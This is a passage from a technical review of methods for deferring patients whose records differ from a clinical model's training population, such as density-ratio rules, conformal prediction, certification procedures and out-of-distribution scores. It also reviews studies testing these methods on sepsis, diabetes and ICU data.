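c × D_k(P‖Q) + 2dk log₂(3n) / n

for every k of at least 1, so the hospital can use whichever k gives the lowest value. The first term is the cost of deferring the excess mass. The second is a standard limit on the model's error rate at A, multiplied by k because the remaining patients can be up to k times as common at B.

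For the two age distributions, with 10,000 records from each hospital, c = 0.15 and a single age cut-off (d = 2), the bound is 6.3% at k = 1, 3.4% at k = 3 and 3.7% at k = 5, compared with 15% for deferring everyone. For a linear classifier with eight predictors, the best bound is about 8%, assuming the populations still differ only in age. With 2,188 records, the size of the heart attack dataset that Riley and colleagues describe, this bound rises to 16%, which is worse than deferring everyone.

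The proof uses the density ratio, but the method never calculates it. A hospital that knew both densities could meet the bound with the random rule described earlier. The min-max method chooses the deferrals with the lowest worst-case loss, so it must do at least as well as that rule.

### Why clinical outcomes rarely meet the assumptions

The theorem requires that some classifier in the chosen class give the correct outcome for every patient at both hospitals. The outcomes recorded at A must also be free of noise. Clinical data rarely meet these conditions. If two patients with identical records have different outcomes, no classifier fits both, and the method has no classifiers to consider.

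Kalai and Kanade's version for linear regression allows noisy outcomes, but it requires the average outcome to be an exactly linear function of the characteristics. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the risk would have to rise or fall in a straight line with each characteristic. The guarantee also covers a different kind of error, the squared difference between the prediction and the true average outcome.

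Relaxing the assumption for classifiers weakens the guarantee. In one version of PQ learning that allows noise, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the guaranteed level cannot fall below a constant times the square root of the best classifier's error rate. If the best classifier is wrong for 4% of patients, that square root is 20%.

The method is also hard to compute. To find the least favourable classifier, it fits a new classifier to A's records, which are given very large weights, and B's records, which are labelled with the opposite of the model's predictions. Doing this exactly is intractable for many simple classes of model. Hospitals could use ordinary software instead, but the theorem would no longer apply.

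The bound also applies only to the average over repeated samples. Any one group of B's patients may contain more unfamiliar people than usual, and Kalai and Kanade prove that no method can avoid some excess loss from this. The excess shrinks as the number of patients grows, so it matters less than the assumption about outcomes.

### Rejecting a whole population

A hospital might find it easier to decide whether to use a model at all than to choose which patients to use it for. In testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm either returns a model with a low error rate at B or rejects B's entire population. It must return a model if B's population is identical to the training population.

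Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that this is computationally no easier than PQ learning when the training population can take any form. They show how to convert an algorithm that rejects whole populations into one that rejects individual patients. If the original algorithm accepts B, the model keeps everyone. If it rejects B, it has detected a difference between the hospitals, which the conversion uses to build a classifier that guesses a record's origin slightly better than chance. By combining such classifiers, it divides patients into regions of three types:

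| Type of region | Decision |
|---|---|
| The original algorithm accepts the patients in it | Keep them and use a model fitted to the region |
| At least 1/ε times as common at B as at A | Reject them |
| At least 1/ε times as common at A as at B | Keep them with an arbitrary prediction, since B has few |

The second row is a density-ratio rule for regions, with τ = 1/ε. If ε is 1%, it rejects only regions that are at least 100 times as common at B. It keeps regions with lower ratios because the algorithm has checked that it can predict accurately there. An ordinary density-ratio rule has no such check, so it needs a lower threshold and defers some patients unnecessarily.

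Klivans and colleagues also use the equivalence to show that, for linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, unless the algorithm can rely on assumptions about the training population. They report that in 2024 Goel and colleagues developed the first efficient PQ learning algorithms for several classes of model, assuming normally distributed training data. Health records rarely fit that assumption because they contain yes-or-no diagnoses and skewed laboratory values.

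Klivans and colleagues avoid the difficulty in another way, by letting the algorithm request the correct outcome for any combination of characteristics. A hospital can't do this, because it can't observe an outcome for a combination that no real patient has.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. It needs patients at A who have known outcomes and were not in the model's training data. It scores how poorly the model's prediction matched each of these patients' actual outcomes, then sets a cutoff at the 90th percentile of the scores, with a small correction for sample size. A new patient's set contains every outcome whose score would be at or below the cutoff. If new patients come from the same population, the sets contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time.

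Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift in 2019. Their version weights each of A's patients in proportion to w(x) when calculating the percentile. It also includes the new patient, weighted the same way, and assigns them the worst possible score because their outcome is unknown.

If the new patient accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, the set must contain every outcome. With 100 patients from A whose ratios add up to 100, this happens when the new patient's ratio exceeds 11.1. A hospital that defers patients whose sets contain both death and survival would therefore defer a 90-year-old with a ratio of 12.2. With 1,000 patients from A whose ratios add up to 1,000, the limit rises to about 111.

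The guarantee applies to B's patients as a whole, so the error rate among the kept patients can be higher. Suppose the prediction sets miss the true outcome for 10 of 100 patients, and 60 of the sets contain both outcomes. Those 60 cannot be wrong, so all 10 errors fall among the 40 patients the model keeps, whose sets contain a single outcome, and their error rate is 25%.

The 90% figure is also an average over possible samples from A, so an unlucky sample could give a lower percentage. Park and colleagues' PAC prediction sets instead meet the error limit at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. If the ratios are estimates, the method uses a confidence interval for each and chooses a threshold that meets the limit for any values within those intervals. The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true ratios, and it still applies to all patients together rather than only those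 the model keeps.

Ordinary weighted conformal prediction has no such margin for estimated ratios. If the estimates ŵ(x) come from separate data and average 1 over the training population, the 90% guarantee holds for the population they describe, which may differ from B's. The error rate at B can be higher by up to

½ E_P|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

In the five-covariate simulation, the average difference of 0.69 would allow about 35 percentage points of extra error. The actual extra error was probably much smaller, but a hospital could not confirm this without knowing the true ratios.

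### SCoRE and errors among kept patients

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend conformal methods to the decision to keep or defer. Their method, SCoRE, works with any prediction model and any loss between 0 and 1. It can control either of two quantities:

- The marginal deployment risk is the average loss from kept patients, spread over all patients. It corresponds to the share of patients whom the model keeps and gets wrong.
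- The selective deployment risk is the average loss per kept patient in a group of new patients, averaged over repeated samples. In large groups, it is close to the selective risk.

SCoRE ranks patients by a score, such as their predicted loss, and lower scores are safer. To control the marginal risk under covariate shift, it keeps a new patient if

(w_new + Σ wᵢLᵢ) / (w_new + Σ wᵢ) ≤ the chosen limit,

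where the first sum covers A's patients who rank at least as safe as the new one, and the second covers all of A's patients in the sample. The new patient enters the numerator with the maximum loss of 1. If every ratio is 1, A supplies 999 patients and the limit is 5%, SCoRE keeps the new patient when the model was wrong about no more than 49 of those who rank at least as safe.

The formula also limits how high a kept patient's density ratio can be. With 100 patients from A whose ratios add up to 100, no patient with a ratio above 5.3 can pass a 5% limit, however safe the prediction looks. With 1,000 patients, the cut-off is 53. SCoRE therefore defers patients with high ratios only when A's sample is too small to support a decision about them, whereas a fixed τ does not depend on the sample size.

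The proof uses an e-value, a non-negative number E calculated for each patient so that the average of E × L is at most 1. SCoRE keeps a patient if E is at least 1 divided by the limit. A kept patient's loss L is therefore at most the limit × E × L, which averages no more than the limit. To control the selective risk in a group of m patients, SCoRE keeps the largest number r of patients whose e-values are all at least m / (limit × r). With 50 patients and a 10% limit, it can keep 25 if their e-values are all at least 20.

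If the ratios are known, both guarantees hold for samples of any size. If they are estimated, Bai and Jin prove only that the risk approaches or falls below the limit as the samples grow and the estimates converge to the true ratios. An adjusted version also requires large samples, but it works if either the estimated ratios or the model of expected loss converges.

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care, using 10,000 records from the MIMIC-IV dataset. The risk stayed close to its target, but all the patients came from the same population, so the test did not assess SCoRE under shift. They also tested it on drug candidates with an artificial shift, using a domain classifier to estimate the ratios. SCoRE controlled both risks across 100 repetitions, but the shift was mild. No molecule's ratio could be more than twice another's, so a rule with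 τ = 5 would have deferred none of them. SCoRE also controlled both risks in simulations of three other shifts, again with estimated ratios.

### Certifying error and coverage together

SCoRE can meet its error limit by deferring every patient, because it counts a group with no kept patients as having no loss. A hospital that buys a model to reduce its clinicians' workload also needs a minimum coverage. The preprint *Certify or Refuse* gives a procedure that either returns a rule that meets both the error limit and the minimum coverage, at a confidence level such as 95%, or certifies no rule.

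The hospital first fixes a list of candidate thresholds on a score. The procedure then applies two tests to each threshold. The coverage test needs only B's records without outcomes. It counts how many patients the rule would keep and checks that a lower confidence bound on that share is above the floor. The error test needs A's records with outcomes. The selective risk at B is at or below the limit a when

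E_P[w(x) × g(x) × (L − a)] ≤ 0,

where g(x) is 1 for kept patients and 0 for the rest. The procedure checks that an upper confidence bound on this average is below zero.

For the three age groups used to choose τ, suppose the model keeps everyone under 80 and A supplies 1,000 patients. The earlier calculation gave weighted errors of 40, a total weight of 600 and a selective risk of 6.7%. With a limit of 10%, the average is (40 − 60) / 1,000 = −0.02, with a standard error of about 0.006, so the rule passes at 95% confidence. With a limit of 7%, the average is only −0.002. The rule still meets the limit, but 1,000 patients are too few to show this at 95% confidence. By the same approximation, A would need to supply about 22,000.

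*Certify or Refuse* proves a general version of this pattern. Let s be the gap between the required coverage and the highest coverage possible at the error limit. Let κ be the amount by which the error rate exceeds the limit among the patients who would be next in line to be kept. When s is small, the numbers of records needed are roughly proportional to

- coverage floor / (κs)² for A's records with outcomes, and
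- coverage floor / s² for B's records without outcomes.

Halving the gap therefore quadruples both. If κ is 0.1, A needs about 100 times as many records as B, ignoring constant factors. In the main simulation, the number of labelled records needed scaled as the gap to the power −2.002, almost exactly the predicted −2. In two other simulations, the exponents were −1.6 and −1.8.

### Unknown density ratios

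These sample sizes assume the ratios are known. *Certify or Refuse* proves that if the hospital knows only that no ratio exceeds some limit of 2 or more, no valid procedure can reliably certify every achievable target. The proof uses an error limit and a coverage floor of 50%. For any number of records, however large, there is a pair of populations for which the target is comfortably achievable but the procedure refuses at least half the time.

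Suppose every patient's record is unique, and the model is wrong for half of A's patients with no visible pattern. B's population might contain only the patients the model gets right or only those it gets wrong. Either way, the ratio is 2 for one half of A's patients and 0 for the other. B's records without outcomes look the same in both cases, because no finite sample would contain enough matching records to distinguish the two cases.

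Some guarantees are possible without estimated ratios. If the ratio has an upper limit, B's error rate is at most that limit times A's. The theorem concerns error-rate targets that this bound is too loose to confirm.

*Certify or Refuse* makes certification possible by assuming that patients fall into a fixed number of groups chosen in advance, such as the three age groups, and that the ratio is the same for everyone within a group. The procedure estimates each group's ratio by counting records and makes the error test stricter to allow for inaccuracy in those estimates.

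The guarantee can fail if the ratio varies within a group. Suppose that, among patients aged 80 and over, the oldest are both the most over-represented at B and the most often misclassified. A single ratio for the group would then understate the errors at B. In a simulation designed to have this problem, the procedure certified rules that broke the limits, and its own tests did not detect the failure.

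### The 1,024-setting audit

The preprint tested the certificate on 1,024 simulated settings (256 combinations of conditions at each of four shift strengths), repeating each at least 1,000 times. The last column counts the settings in which a method broke the error limit or the coverage floor significantly more often than the permitted 5%.

| Method | Settings with any certificate | Settings with too many violations |
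|---|---|---|
| Certificate with known ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Certificate with estimated ratios | 8 | 0 |
| Error limit without a coverage floor | 112 | 108 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Plain estimates without a safety margin | 1,024 | 662 |

There were no violations with either version of the certificate. The failures of the bottom three methods show that it is dangerous to rely on them to guarantee both limits. They were not designed to do so, and the failures do not contradict the guarantees they do make.

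With estimated ratios, the procedure avoided violations mainly because it almost never certified. Eight settings are limited evidence, although a separate run with four groups also had no violations in 16,297 certifications. In one setting, the version with known ratios certified every time with a sample size of 16,384, while the version with estimated ratios needed 1,048,576 to do the same. The preprint cautions that this 64-fold difference overstates how much extra data is needed to estimate the ratios, because the two versions also differ in how they test coverage and divide the permitted error probability between tests.

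With a sample size of about one million, the certificate succeeded every time with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with 16 or more. Few hospitals could collect that many records for a single model. However, the sample size needed depends partly on the method of counting records in each group, and the preprint does not prove that a better estimator would need as many.

### How deferral makes the remaining error easier to estimate

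The precision of the error test depends only on the patients the model keeps, because g(x) is 0 for everyone else. A deferred patient with a ratio of 1,000 therefore adds nothing to the variance. For estimating the selective risk, n records from A are worth about

n × (E_P[w(x)g(x)])² / E_P[w(x)²g(x)].

The effective sample size from the earlier sections, computed only over kept patients, is at least n × coverage / τ when the rule defers everyone with a density ratio w(x) above τ. This holds because w(x)² is at most τ × w(x) for each kept patient.

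The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which each covariate's mean differs by one standard deviation between the hospitals. Hospital A supplies 10,000 records, and the density ratios are exact.

| Number of covariates | Coverage at τ = 5 | Effective sample size, all patients | Effective sample size, kept patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 3,700 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 67% | 1,400 | 3,700 |
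| 5 | 35% | 67 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 14% | 0.45 | 800 |

With ten covariates, B cannot estimate the model's error rate for its whole population, but it can for the 14% of patients the model keeps. This is a stronger argument for density-ratio deferral than the claim that the model is usually wrong about deferred patients. B defers those patients because it cannot tell from A's records whether the model is right about them.

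Simulations in *Certify or Refuse* support the importance of the kept patients. Across 640 simulated populations, the number of records needed for certification had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure of how much the density ratios varied among kept patients, but only 0.03 with the effective sample size for the whole population. In a second set of simulations, the correlation with the kept-patient measure fell to 0.50, partly because many populations reached the maximum sample size without a certificate. The preprint chose patients by a model score instead of their density ratio, so it did not directly test the gain in the table.

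A coverage floor limits this advantage of B. In the ten-covariate example, a hospital that needs the model to handle half of its patients would have to keep many with ratios above 5, and the effective sample size would fall again.

The preprint's only test on real data involved question answering, not patients. It calibrated two language models on questions about one collection of texts, SQuAD, and applied them to questions about news articles. The target was an error rate of at most 10% while answering at least 60% of questions. The procedure issued no certificate for either model in any of the 1,000 repetitions. This was correct, because when the answers were later checked, the models were estimated to meet the error limit on only 5% and 21% of questions. With plain estimates and no safety margin, the first model would have been approved in 99.9% of repetitions, with an actual error rate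 of 28%.

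## How has deferral of unfamiliar patients performed on health records?

The closest evidence from health records comes from the studies below, which examine scores that flag patients whose records look unusual compared with the training data, or about whom the model is uncertain. None of these studies thresholds a density ratio between two populations, so their results are only indirect evidence about density-ratio deferral. They can still help show whether models tend to be wrong about unfamiliar patients.

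### COMPOSER's check for unfamiliar records

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues built COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 4 to 48 hours (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, 2021). They used records of 515,720 patients from the intensive care units and emergency departments of two American hospital systems. They trained the network on 80% of an initial group of patients from the University of California San Diego, then tested it on the other 20%, on later San Diego patients and on patients from Emory University Hospital.

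Before predicting, COMPOSER compares the patient's record with two stored sets of training examples, one septic and one non-septic. The check has four steps:

1. The network condenses the record into a short list of numbers.
2. It measures how similar this list is to each example in a stored set.
3. It calculates the share of stored examples that fit in with the set no better than the new record does.
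4. If this share is above 5% for either set, COMPOSER gives a risk score. Otherwise, it marks the hour as indeterminate.

For example, if a set has 1,000 examples and only 30 of them fit as poorly as the new record, the share is 3% and the record fails against that set. COMPOSER rejects the record if it also fails against the other set. This method is a form of conformal prediction, but it tests whether the record is typical instead of producing a set of possible outcomes.

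COMPOSER's check produces an out-of-distribution score, because it does not account for how common similar records are at the new hospital. However, Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples partly by how much data each was missing and how well the model predicted its outcome. A record therefore passes if it resembles cases that COMPOSER handled well, much as in Heng and Soh's modified distance scores.

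Over more than six million hourly predictions, COMPOSER marked about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours as indeterminate. The table shows the range across patient groups for each type of unit.

| Unit | Non-septic hours rejected | Septic hours rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6% to 27.8% | 12.4% to 13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6% to 16.1% | 6.5% to 9.9% |

Rejection could leave a patient with sepsis without a risk score when one is needed. COMPOSER rejected every septic hour for a median of 1.1% of septic patients across the six patient groups. If that share applied to Emory's 22,367 septic patients, about 250 would have had no score in any septic hour.

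The ranges in the table include San Diego patients from the same period and units as the training data. COMPOSER therefore rejected about a quarter of non-septic hours in intensive care even with little or no shift, so most of its rejections cannot be a response to a new population. A density-ratio rule with τ = 5 would have deferred almost none of these San Diego patients, because every density ratio is 1 between two random samples of the same population.

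Many of COMPOSER's rejections probably reflect missing data. Clinicians order fewer tests for patients who seem well, and Shashikumar and colleagues limited how much missing data the stored examples could have, so hours with few test results may have looked unfamiliar. This would also help explain why COMPOSER rejected non-septic hours about twice as often as septic ones.

### How much rejection contributed to COMPOSER's results

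Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER at Emory with a baseline, an ordinary neural network that used the same number of input features.

| Unit and measure | COMPOSER | Baseline network |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: false alarms per patient-hour | 0.043 | 0.296 |
| Intensive care: specificity | 90.7% | 67.0% |
| Intensive care: AUC | 0.925 | 0.910 |
| Emergency department: false alarms per patient-hour | 0.038 | 0.172 |
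| Emergency department: specificity | 94.7% | 82.1% |
| Emergency department: AUC | 0.938 | 0.910 |

COMPOSER had 85.5% fewer false alarms than the comparison network in intensive care and 77.9% fewer in the emergency department. But the two networks differ in other ways besides rejection. For instance, COMPOSER gives less weight to old measurements to make it less sensitive to how often a hospital tests its patients. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these features.

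The specificities allow a rough estimate of how much rejection reduced false alarms. In intensive care, the baseline raised a false alarm in 33.0% of non-septic hours and COMPOSER in 9.3%. Suppose COMPOSER rejected 27.8% of those hours, the top of the range, and the baseline was as likely to raise a false alarm in the rejected hours as in the rest. Adding the same rejections to the baseline would have lowered its rate to 23.8%, which accounts for about 9 of the 24 percentage points between the two models. For rejection to explain the whole difference, the baseline would have to have raised a false alarm in at least 85% of the rejected hours. That is possible, but only if those hours were far more error-prone than average.

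The baseline's reported share of correct alarms is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Shashikumar and colleagues report 23.0% for Emory's intensive care units, but only 2.9% of hours there were septic, so a network with a specificity of 67% could have had at most about 8% of its alarms correct. They may have counted alarms differently for the two measures, but the discrepancy makes the size of the improvement less certain.

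COMPOSER also produced 78% fewer false alarms than a commercial sepsis model in San Diego's intensive care units, though this was again a comparison between two different models. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina and colleagues (2024) later studied COMPOSER's effects on patients. Even a clear benefit from the whole system would not show how much rejecting unfamiliar records contributed.

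### ODROP and the onset of chronic disease

A rejection curve gives more direct evidence, because it shows how the same model's performance changes as more patients are rejected. Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem*, plotted such curves for models that predict whether a person will develop diabetes, high blood pressure or dyslipidaemia (abnormal blood fats) within a year. They trained the models on health checkups from Hirosaki, in northern Japan, and tested them on checkups from Wakayama, where the average age was 65, compared with 56 in Hirosaki.

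Their method, ODROP, rejects people with high out-of-distribution scores before the model makes a prediction. Tosaki and colleagues tried five scores, all learned from the Hirosaki data:

- The reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to rebuild it. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar record.
- The spread of the predicted probabilities from five neural networks.
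- The part of the five networks' combined uncertainty that comes from disagreement between them.
- An energy score, based on the size of one network's raw outputs.
- A variant of the energy score, based on how far the network's internal features lie from the centre of each outcome group.

The AUC was lower in Wakayama than in Hirosaki, by 0.11 for diabetes, 0.09 for dyslipidaemia and 0.02 for high blood pressure. The table shows the best result in Wakayama for each disease.

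| Disease | People who did and did not develop it | AUC without rejection | Best AUC with rejection | Share rejected | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 12 and 300 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 31.1% | Reconstruction error |
| Dyslipidaemia | 22 and 71 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 34% | Reconstruction error |
| High blood pressure | 33 and 146 | About 0.81 | 0.875 | 30.7% | Network disagreement |

Within Hirosaki, where there was no shift between cities, the best scores raised the AUC by only 0.015 to 0.021. The larger gains in Wakayama would be expected if the scores identified the errors that the shift caused.

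Twelve cases of diabetes among 312 people are too few to establish this. With so few cases, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08. If the model had ranked one of those 12 people below everyone who stayed healthy, rejecting that person alone would have raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.87. Tosaki and colleagues also chose the best of five scores and the best rejection rate using the same Wakayama data, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

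The benefit of deferral depended on which score was used to identify unfamiliar patients. Only reconstruction error improved the AUC for diabetes, and it barely changed the AUC for high blood pressure. The energy score did not improve the AUC for any of the three diseases, but it did improve the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how many of the people flagged as high-risk develop the disease. A hospital's choice of score could therefore depend on which metric it uses.

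Tosaki and colleagues also found that the people with diabetes whom the rule rejected had lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, than those it kept. The model relied heavily on HbA1c, so their lower values provided less evidence of risk. Rejection apparently raised the AUC by removing people whose diabetes was hard to predict.

It is less clear why these people looked unfamiliar. Average HbA1c was nearly the same, at 5.7% in Hirosaki and 5.8% in Wakayama. The autoencoder scored all 334 checkup items, while each prediction model used only 20, so items that the model did not use could have caused much of the unfamiliarity. For example, 68% of people in Hirosaki reported no trouble with waking at night or early in the morning, compared with 26% in Wakayama.

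A density-ratio rule might have rejected very different people from those ODROP rejected. If age is normally distributed in both places, the ratio for age alone never exceeds about 2.2, so a rule that used only age, with τ = 5, would reject nobody. A domain classifier that used all 334 items might separate the two places so well that the rule rejected almost everyone. Unlike a density-ratio rule, ODROP needs no Wakayama records to build its scores, which Tosaki and colleagues consider an advantage because privacy rules can prevent hospitals from sharing data.

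### Readmission to intensive care in three Dutch hospitals

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an autoencoder score tracked a model's performance in a much larger dataset, but did not test a deferral rule. The models predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it. The data covered 44,837 patients from Amsterdam University Medical Center and two large teaching hospitals, OLVG and Maasstad.

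On patients from the Amsterdam academic hospital, the hospital's own model had an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.697 for the Maasstad model, 0.705 for the OLVG model, and 0.711 for a model trained on both teaching hospitals' data. Dam and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the two teaching hospitals' data, then grouped patients by how poorly it reconstructed their records.

The teaching hospitals' models performed at a fairly level standard as this score rose, whereas they should have become less accurate if unfamiliarity caused errors. Only the academic hospital's own model, which had learned from patients like these, became less accurate. When Dam and colleagues excluded patients who had undergone cardiac surgery, all the models performed similarly. The decline may therefore reflect the mix of surgical and other patients at each score, because the academic hospital's model ranked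 its cardiac surgery patients especially well (0.773, compared with 0.681 for the rest).

Patients above the 99th percentile of the score were the only group on which every model did worse. This supports deferring the most extreme cases, but the evidence is limited because one percent of the academic hospital's patients is about 150 people, of whom only about nine would return to intensive care or die within a week.

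The cardiac surgery patients also provide an approximate test of the density ratio. Maasstad does not perform cardiac surgery, so the ratio is undefined when its model is used at either of the other hospitals. Cardiac surgery patients made up about 60% of OLVG's test patients and 47% of the academic hospital's, which gives the ratios in the table. The AUCs and risks are for cardiac surgery patients only.

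| Model from | Tested at | Density ratio for cardiac surgery | AUC | AUC of the test hospital's own model | Average predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | OLVG | Undefined | 0.641 | 0.716 | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| Maasstad | Academic hospital | Undefined | 0.709 | 0.773 | 6.0% | 2.2% |
| OLVG | Academic hospital | 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.773 | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Academic hospital | OLVG | 1.3 | 0.659 | 0.716 | 3.7% | 4.3% |

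A rule based only on whether a patient had cardiac surgery would defer everyone in the first two rows and nobody in the last two. The Maasstad model lost the most AUC relative to the local models, which gives some support for deferring those patients. But the academic hospital's model lost almost as much at OLVG, where the ratio was only 1.3, and these AUCs varied considerably between random splits of the data.

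The OLVG model had the worst calibration. It overestimated the risk of the academic hospital's cardiac surgery patients almost fourfold, even though its training data included many cardiac surgery patients. Dam and colleagues suggest that the hospitals organize admission and discharge differently and use different surgical techniques, with OLVG mostly using minimally invasive surgery. If so, this is concept shift, which the density ratio cannot detect.

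Comparing scores between hospitals was more informative in one case. On OLVG patients, the academic hospital's autoencoder scores agreed more closely with OLVG's own scores than Maasstad's did (0.646 versus 0.481). The academic hospital's prediction model also lost less AUC on those patients (0.030 versus 0.050). This is only one pair of comparisons, and cardiac surgery accounted for much of the difference in agreement.

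### When a model does not recognize unfamiliar patients

A deferral rule that relies on a model's own uncertainty works only if the model is less certain about cases it has not learned to handle. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested this with models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using data from one Boston hospital (MIMIC-III) and from many American hospitals (eICU). It compared several estimates of uncertainty with two out-of-distribution scores, one from an autoencoder and one from a simpler statistical model of the data.

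The first test multiplied one measurement in each record by up to 10,000, as a data-entry or unit error might do. As the error grew, most of the uncertainty estimates became worse at identifying the corrupted records, and eventually did worse than random guessing. A neural network divides the space of possible records into regions with different predictions. These regions can extend indefinitely, so an extreme value can place a record far from any boundary, where the network is most confident. The two out-of-distribution scores did not have this problem.

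In the second test, Ulmer and colleagues removed a group of patients from the training data, such as patients with epilepsy or of a particular ethnicity, then checked whether the scores could identify them. In MIMIC-III, the scores identified only newborns well. Even the out-of-distribution scores performed poorly on most of the other groups, possibly because these patients were scattered among the remaining training patients.

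Relying on uncertainty estimates to decide which patients to defer can be dangerous. For emergency admissions, the models predicted death with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for most models on MIMIC-III patients overall. Yet the uncertainty estimates identified these patients little better than chance, so a hospital that deferred only uncertain cases would have kept many of the poor predictions.

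The third test had the opposite result. The out-of-distribution scores were best at distinguishing MIMIC-III patients from eICU patients, and a plot of the two datasets showed almost no overlap. But models trained on one dataset predicted deaths well in the other. A rule that deferred every patient who looked unfamiliar would have rejected most of these useful predictions.

A density-ratio rule with τ = 5 would probably have made the same mistake, because it keeps few patients when a domain classifier can separate two datasets almost perfectly. The records' 588 features included how many times staff took each measurement, so differences in recording habits may account for much of the separation.

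### Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar patients

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) later tested many more scores, including seven that model the training data and 17 that use a trained prediction model, on eICU and on MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston dataset. The table shows the AUC for detecting unfamiliar patients, where 0.5 is chance. The last column uses a simple neural network's highest predicted probability and treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity.

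| Training patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best score based on training data | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular intensive care | Other first care units | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| eICU, white patients | Other ethnic groups | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Aged 70 or under | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| eICU, over 70 | Aged 70 or under | 0.51 | 0.46 |

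The best scores identified records from another dataset almost perfectly but barely detected a difference in age. The network usually made more confident predictions for eICU patients than for the MIMIC-IV patients it was trained on, which explains the AUC of 0.13. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that a transformer, a different type of network, was less overconfident. Scores based on distance from the training data also did better than most other scores that use a trained model.

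No score was best throughout. A normalizing flow, which estimates how likely a record is, had an AUC of 1.00 for identifying MIMIC-IV patients but only 0.32 for identifying patients from other care units. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) had earlier found a flow to be the best of six scores at detecting several groups in Amsterdam intensive care data. Its AUC was above 0.90 for patients with COVID-19, while three of the other scores had AUCs above 0.70. For patients on certain heart and blood pressure drugs, the flow's AUC was as high as 0.98.

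The Amsterdam result is encouraging because a new disease such as COVID-19 is a strong reason to check for unfamiliar patients. But these AUCs measure only how well a score recognizes a group of patients, so they don't show whether the model's predictions for that group are wrong.

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) compared an ensemble of ordinary neural networks with a model designed to be less certain about patients who differed more from its training data. Both predicted deaths in MIMIC-III about equally well, with an AUC of about 0.85, but the second model was better at recognizing unfamiliar records. The study created the unfamiliar patients by replacing or swapping entries in their records, so the results provide little evidence about errors on real patients from another hospital.

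### Looking only at variables that affect the prediction

Many of these scores treat every difference from the training data as potentially important. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2026) proposes a score called OutPro that is based only on variables that help predict the outcome. It uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each divide patients into groups by rules such as "age above 70 and creatinine above 2".

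The method tests whether a variable matters by removing its condition from a rule and checking whether outcomes change among the patients who fit the rule. Age matters if removing its condition brings in patients with much lower risk, whereas the method treats height as noise if removing its condition changes almost nothing.

For a new patient, OutPro finds the rules that the patient fits and relaxes them one important variable at a time. Training patients who often fit the relaxed rules, across many variables, become the comparison group. The score is the new patient's average distance from this group, measured only on the important variables. If age and creatinine are important but height is not, a very tall patient with typical age and creatinine would receive a low score, while a standard distance score might flag them.

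Lu and Ishwaran report that OutPro did especially well when a few targeted variables changed slightly or the relationships between variables changed. They also used it to study differences in lymph node removal among patients with oesophageal cancer. These results concern detection and survival analysis, so they do not show how deferring patients with high scores would affect a model's error rate.

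A hospital could use the same idea to identify variables that do not affect the model's errors and leave them out of the density ratio. In the Japanese checkup data, these might include hundreds of items that the diabetes model did not use, provided they did not affect the risk in some other way.

However, because the variables are selected using the training data, the score may leave out a condition that almost none of the training patients have, even in a population where it is common. The forest cannot learn from so few cases that the condition matters. Lu and Ishwaran also point out that their score cannot detect concept shift if the mix of patients stays the same.

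### When unfamiliarity predicted error

The results varied with the reason a patient looked unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity was most useful when the training data lacked a clinically distinct group, such as cardiac surgery patients at Maasstad, or when a score was extreme. It was least useful when two datasets differed in ways that had little effect on the outcome, as MIMIC-III and eICU apparently did. A hospital therefore needs to know why its patients look different before deciding to defer them.

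Moderate scores are harder to interpret. ODROP's gains came from rejecting about a third of people, whereas the Dutch external models performed about equally well across most of the score range. The Dutch study is much larger, so it is a better guide to what a hospital should expect from a moderate threshold. But it tested only one type of score on one clinical outcome, and the result could differ for other scores or outcomes.

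A density ratio might do better than these scores if a group such as emergency admissions, whose individual records look ordinary, became much more common. But it would also pick up differences in how the hospitals record data.

Researchers could test this with existing datasets by training a domain classifier on San Diego and Emory records, without using Emory's outcomes, and deferring the patients with the highest density ratios. They could then compare the error rate among the remaining patients with the rate from COMPOSER's check at the same coverage. Using the same prediction model for both methods would isolate the effect of deferral, which was not possible when COMPOSER was compared with a different network.

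## How has deferral performed on medical images from other populations?

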